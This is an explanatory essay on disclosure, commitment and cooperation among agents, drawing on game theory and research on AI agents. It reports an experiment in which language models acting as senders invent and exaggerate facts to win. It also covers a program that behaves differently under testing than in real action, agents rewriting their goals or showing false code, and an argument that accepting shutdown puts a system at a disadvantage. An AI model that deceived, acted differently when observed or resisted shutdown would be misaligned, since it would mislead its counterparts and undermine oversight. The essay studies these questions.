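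The receiver's reward rises with the accuracy of its estimates and falls with each check. The sender's reward rises when the receiver estimates some facts accurately and others highly, but the sender loses all of that reward if a perfectly reliable check contradicts one of its claims. Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game. Mahmud and colleagues measured how much each sender left out (omission), how far it misstated checkable facts (invention, which they call fabrication) and how far it misstated uncheckable ones (exaggeration). All three measures give more weight to more important facts. The table shows the averages for the versions with 12 facts.

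| | Omission | Invention | Exaggeration | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

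GPT-4.1-mini told no measurable lies as a sender, yet it scored only 0.06 less than the best sender. As a receiver, its estimates of the facts were about as accurate as those of most other models, but it came last by a long way, apparently because it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model. Kimi-K2 was the best sender but a weak receiver, and Gemini was the weakest sender but a strong receiver, though five models are too few to show that the two skills conflict.

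Lying about checkable facts was risky. If all 12 facts counted equally, a sender could gain at most 1/12 by inventing one score, but would lose a reward of roughly 0.6 if caught. One such lie stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of about 12%, according to the deterrence formula. A receiver that made one reliable check, chosen at random from six checkable claims, would catch the lie 17% of the time. Inventing facts is therefore worthwhile only if receivers check less than this, use unreliable checks or check the wrong claims. With 24 facts, receivers caught Kimi-K2's inventions more often, and Grok overtook it as the best sender. Grok invented about as much, but receivers caught it much less often.

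Mahmud and colleagues also varied what the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. As checking became weaker, the receiver also grew more suspicious and rejected more true claims.

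The version without checks also made claims free, so some of the extra lying may have come from Grok making more claims. The instructions told senders to persuade the receiver and maximise their own score, so the results show how these models lie when lying serves their assigned goal, not how often they would lie otherwise.

Receivers could also do better by checking less. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a suggested spending limit and a summary of how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the games with 24 facts, Grok spent about 19% less on checks, its estimates were no less accurate, and its average score rose by 6.5%.

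## Making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment

Some states, like Japan in 1904, can't prove their strength without exposing a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, look for a solution to this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In their main example, a country disputes territory with a rival that doesn't know whether the country's army is strong or weak. The country could let inspectors verify its army's strength, but they would also find its weak point.

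Suppose the territory is worth $100 and war would cost each side $20, as in Fearon's example. The country has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, so it expects $50 from war if strong and $10 if weak. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the army is strong, and it can make one offer. If it offers $50, the country always accepts and the rival keeps $50. If it offers $10, only a weak country accepts, but the rival gets $66 on average. It therefore offers $10, and a strong country fights.

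The rival would offer $50 if inspectors confirmed that the army was strong. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is the weak point. A surprise attack on the weak site would gain the rival $10 and cost the country $15, while an attack on the other would cost the rival $15. The rival would attack only after an inspection, because a guess is too risky. A strong country that let inspectors in would then end up with $35 instead of the $50 it expects from war, so it keeps them out.

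Suppose the rival first binds itself to leave the weak point alone, and to give the country $60 if the inspectors find a strong army and $20 if they find a weak one. The country gains $10 whether its army is strong or weak, and the rival's average rises from $66 to $68. The country should then admit the inspectors, provided it can be sure the rival is bound. Two farmers could rely on a court to enforce such a commitment, but states often can't, so DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that can read each other's commitments directly.

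### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how such agents could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 0.

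Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could limit them to by punishing them.

Programs that compare texts are fragile, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two people who wrote slightly different versions of the same program would defect on each other. A program could instead cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. Two such programs do cooperate with each other, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Programs may also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game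 Theory*, found that more transparency between programs makes more cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A device that discloses only to its match

In all this work on programs, the players have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton add it. Each agent learns its own type and then submits a *device*, at the same time as the others. The device follows three rules:

1. It discloses its owner's type to every agent that has submitted the matching device, and to nobody else.
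2. If all the agents have submitted matching devices, it carries out its owner's part of an agreed plan, which may depend on everyone's type.
3. If one agent has submitted something else, it joins the other devices in punishing that agent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome that meets two conditions, and no other outcome can be an equilibrium. First, some joint plan must be able to produce the outcome. Second, every type of every agent must expect to do at least as well under it as under the harshest punishment the others can impose without knowing the agent's type, assuming the agent responds to that punishment as well as it can.

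The proof is short. If all the devices match, the agents learn each other's types and can carry out the plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other, so they can coordinate the punishment, but not to the agent they are punishing. By the second condition, this agent can't do better than it would have done under the plan. That is true even if its device would have behaved exactly like the matching one, because the others respond to which device it submitted.

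For the converse, suppose an outcome gives some agent less than it could get under any punishment. That agent would gain by submitting a device that ignores the others and takes its best action, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

The deal over the territory meets both conditions. If the country punished the rival by fighting no matter what the rival offered, the rival would get $38 on average, well below the $68 it gets under the deal. If the rival forced a war, the country would get at most $50 if strong and $10 if weak, compared with $60 and $20 under the deal.

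A weak country would like the $60 meant for a strong one, so the deal isn't incentive compatible. This would rule it out in the model from Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), where agents can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types, so a weak country could submit a strong one's device. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's device, the plan depends on the type an agent proves, so a weak country can only disclose that it is weak and get $20, or refuse and face punishment.

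In this example, the two sides can avoid war without proof. But a deal that always avoids war without proof has to give both types of country the same amount, which must be at least $50. A country could insist on $50 by committing to fight if offered less. The rival would then get $50, which is less than the $66 it could expect if neither side could make commitments. With proof, the two sides can keep the peace on terms that benefit both.

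Disclosure doesn't always have to be conditional, either. If the country could prove its strength without showing its weak point, unravelling would reveal its type, as it did with the drilling rigs. But an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes a contest in which agents may keep quiet even with no weak point to hide. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract, the one that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. The contract is worth between 0 and 1 to each firm, with every value equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each spends half the square of that value. On average, the two firms together spend half of what the contract is worth to the winner.

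With matching devices, both firms could disclose their values, and the one with the higher value could win by spending almost nothing. A firm that valued the contract at 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64, twice as much as before. Once the losing firm had seen the plan, it would be tempted to spend slightly more than the winner, but its device would prevent this.

### What the theorem assumes

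Conditional disclosure works only if agents can prove their types. Inspectors can assess an army's strength, but Ines can't prove the highest price she would pay for Tom's pump. If she and Tom could both prove their price limits, conditional disclosure would remove the efficiency loss that is otherwise unavoidable under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

Commitments also have to be binding. Once the inspectors have left, the rival could gain $10 by attacking the weak point, so the country shouldn't admit them based on a promise the rival could break.

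The others must carry out the punishment even when it hurts them. Suppose the rival submits no matching device and offers a weak country $30. The country's device has to refuse and fight, which leaves the country with $10. The punishers must also keep their own types secret from the agent they are punishing. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes proposed devices that disclose their owners' types to everyone. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, disclosing types to everyone leaves the punishers open to exploitation, so those devices support fewer outcomes. The theorem covers only agents that deviate alone. In a group, two agents that switched to a different device together might both gain.

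Finally, the theorem allows many outcomes, so the agents have to settle on one. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's own version of the deal, the country's share equals its chance of winning, which here means $70 if it is strong and $30 if it is weak. The rival would then get $58 on average, less than the $66 it could expect without devices. The deal can still be an equilibrium because the rival would get only $38 if the country punished it. If the country submitted a device for this deal and the rival submitted one for the $60 and $20 deal, the devices wouldn't match and the two sides would fight.

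*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies clashes like this between programs whose owners know each other's payoffs. In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their owners to meet. The first slot gives one owner a payoff of 3 and the other 1, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third gives each owner 1. If the assistants insist on different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0.

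DiGiovanni and colleagues propose giving each program a fallback. If the programs would otherwise clash and both fallbacks specify the same better outcome, the programs switch to it. An owner loses no bargaining power by naming the third slot, because 1 is the least that either owner gets from any efficient outcome. Under mild assumptions about what the owners expect of each other, they prefer programs that secure at least this minimum. But DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general. Here the fallback secures a total of 2, while either of the first two slots would have produced 4.

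### Avoiding endless checks

Unlike a program that compares texts, a program that bases its choice on what the other program does may never finish, because the other program's behaviour may depend on its own. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple remedy in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, they run each other in a chain, with 20 links on average, until one cooperates outright. The earlier ones then copy it, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's cooperates only 5% of the time, so with the payoffs used earlier, the defector averages 0.075, compared with 1 for cooperating.

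With three players, each program must run two others, so each run leads to 1.9 more on average and the process may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared source of random numbers, which makes all programs at the same depth stop together. They prove that such programs can support almost every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers, programs that run each other can't support all of those outcomes.

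DiGiovanni and Clifton use the same remedy for conditional disclosure. Their program checks both that the others disclose their types and that they carry out the plan. It can't carry out the plan until it knows everyone's type, so the checks are sure to end only when the random numbers make the programs cooperate outright at two successive levels. If the probability of this at each level is 5%, that takes around 400 levels on average. At this probability, an agent might gain by submitting a different program, but by no more than about 11% of the largest payoff in the game. Lowering the probability to 1% cuts this limit to about 2% but raises the average to around 10,000 levels.

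The programs have to behave in the right way, but they don't have to be identical. However, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program will occasionally punish a program that would have cooperated. It also can't detect how deep in the chain it is. If programs could detect this, one might cooperate while another program was testing it and defect when it acted for real.

Showing a program to other agents may also reveal its owner's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate part of the program, or using a sealed box into which each agent puts a copy of itself. The copies read each other's full code, and tell the agents outside only what the devices disclose and which actions they choose. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents.

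### Agreeing on a model of the situation

DiGiovanni and Clifton assume, as Harsanyi did, that agents start with the same probabilities for each other's types. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) considers agents that model their situation differently and so may fail to cooperate even if neither lies.

Suppose only one of Ines and Tom can water first, and they waste the day if both insist on it. They agree that the farmer with drier fields should go first, but each has only rough measurements. If the fields are equally dry, each has an even chance of concluding that their own are drier, so both insist a quarter of the time. Clifton describes a game with this structure and proposes that the agents agree on a shared model before they act. The farmers could report their measurements, average them and let the average decide who goes first, so that they never clash.

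Each farmer would then have a reason to exaggerate. To discourage this, each can refuse to use the average if the other's report is too far from their own measurement. Small exaggerations may still succeed, and two honest farmers will sometimes refuse each other's reports because their measurements happened to differ a lot. Clifton accepts that agents using this method will sometimes fail to agree, and notes it would be better if they could verify parts of each other's models.

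A shared model can also be wrong. If two states both underestimate how often their warning systems give false alarms, they may agree to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch. And even an accurate model may have an equilibrium in which the agents fight.

### Merging into one agent

Two agents that can't rely on each other's promises might instead merge into a single agent. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI systems will probably be able to cooperate much more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions and acting as one agent.

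Suppose one system wants as much forest as possible and the other wants as many crops as possible. A hill can produce 3 units of forest or 1 of crops, and a plain can produce 1 of forest or 3 of crops. If each system owns half of the hill and half of the plain, each produces 2 units of what it wants. A successor that valued a unit of forest and a unit of crops equally would plant trees on the whole hill and crops on the whole plain, producing 3 units of each. Once the successor takes over, no separate parties remain to break the agreement.

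The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws. Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also argues that a system that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

Honest reports matter even more when the two systems merge, because the successor will pursue whatever goals they give it. If the first system got the successor to count each unit of forest four times, the successor would plant trees on the plain as well. The second system would then get no crops, though it could have grown 2 units alone.

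Reading each other's code may not prevent this, because the code an agent displays may not be the code it runs. The two systems could partly avoid this problem by building the successor together. Both could check the new code as they wrote it and then hand over their resources, without having to trust each other's old code. They would know what the successor would do, but not whether each side had described its goals correctly or handed over everything it owned.

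Many AI systems also learn their behaviour from data, and may not contain a utility function that anyone could extract and combine with another. They could still negotiate over the goals of a successor, much as companies merge without specifying exactly what they want. Such deals are easier when goals are simple. Royal marriages could unite two kingdoms partly because they had to satisfy two families rather than everyone in both countries. Agents with complicated goals might therefore face pressure to simplify them. Conditional commitments may require less than a merger, since programs like Oesterheld's only need to run each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that neural networks could learn the parts of their program that choose actions, though they leave open how to do this in practice.

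The hardest case is an agent that changes its own goals to make an advantageous false claim true. When Tom falsely put the burden of hauling his hay and compost home at 8, he got a share worth 9 to him instead of 6. If he were a program, he could rewrite himself so that he really did mind the hauling that much. The change would be worth making by his original goals, and anyone who then inspected his code would find his claim true.

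The other side could insist on using the goals an agent had before it had any reason to change them, as shown by records of its training and past behaviour. But an agent that expected to negotiate might have changed its goals early. It can also be hard to tell a real change of goals from better concealment, and agents may improve at deception as fast as others improve at detecting it. If the records were enough to establish an agent's goals, the two sides would hardly need to read each other's code.

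Agents could also agree to open themselves to inspection simultaneously, each on condition that the other does the same. Neither could then adjust its goals in response to what it saw, but either could still change them beforehand. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that types are assigned by chance and not chosen by agents. Changing his goals does have a drawback for Tom, since he would go on avoiding hauling that he didn't mind before. This should deter small changes more than ones that would win him a much larger share.

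### A mediator who keeps secrets

Agents that can't prove their types or read each other's commitments may still be able to use a mediator. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who hears each side in private and then makes a proposal that either side can reject. The mediator has no information of her own, no money to offer and no power to enforce anything.

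Suppose two states dispute $100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War destroys $30. A strong state takes the remaining $70 from a weak one, and two states of the same type get $35 each. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's type expects $52.50 from war, so it would refuse an even split. In this case, the best a mediator can do is the following:

- If both states say they are weak, she proposes an even split.
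- If only one says it is strong, she proposes $70 for that state and $30 for the other 62.5% of the time, and an even split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes an even split half the time. Otherwise she walks out, and they fight.

A strong state that is offered an even split can't tell whether its rival is weak. The chance that the rival is weak is three in seven, which makes war worth exactly $50, so the state is willing to accept. If it knew its rival was weak, it would fight, because war would then be worth $70.

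The mediator's walkouts keep weak states honest. A weak state gets $43.75 on average whether it admits its weakness or claims to be strong. If the mediator never walked out, a weak state could get $56.25 by lying.

Under these rules, war breaks out in 12.5% of disputes. If the states told each other their types directly, a strong state would demand $70 from any rival that admitted to being weak. Weak states would then have more reason to lie. To deter such lies, two states that both claimed to be strong would have to fight 80% of the time, and war would break out in 20% of all disputes.

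Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce her decisions. But she must be willing to walk out even when a peaceful deal is still possible, and they concede that without this commitment she may do no better than direct talks. The kind of secret also matters, since Fey and Ramsay found that private meetings have no advantage when states are unsure of each other's costs of war rather than each other's strength.

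In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the theory with a computer mediator and told subjects exactly what rules it followed. Subjects were more honest with the mediator than with each other, especially about being weak, but those who used the mediator reached peaceful agreements no more often than those who talked directly.

Part of the reason is that a little dishonesty can make mediation ineffective. In the example, suppose one weak state in ten claims to be strong. A strong state offered an even split is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak rival, so it expects $50.30 from war instead of $50. If every strong state therefore rejected even splits, war would break out in 47% of disputes. Casella and colleagues found that subjects rejected proposals less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.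 Subjects had little reason to correct their mistakes, which usually cost them very little money.

A mediator therefore requires less of the two sides than DiGiovanni and Clifton's device does, but some wars still happen because she must sometimes walk out to keep the states honest. If both states could prove their strength to her, she would never have to walk out. She could also keep secret anything else the proof revealed, such as the location of a weak point, though both states would have to trust her with it.

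A sealed computer program could take the mediator's place. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an inventor who has to describe an invention to get an investor's money, but fears that the investor will use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent can describe the invention in full. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that if the agents reach a deal, the program releases it as a binding agreement, and if they don't, it releases nothing about the invention and deletes its record of the negotiation.

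Stephenson and colleagues find that this can completely remove the inventor's problem, as long as the invention isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. Above that value, the inventor does better to disclose part of the invention than none of it. The AI agents may make mistakes, but limiting what they can spend and accept preserves most of the benefit. These results depend on the hardware and the program being secure, because an investor who could read the sealed memory would get the invention without paying.
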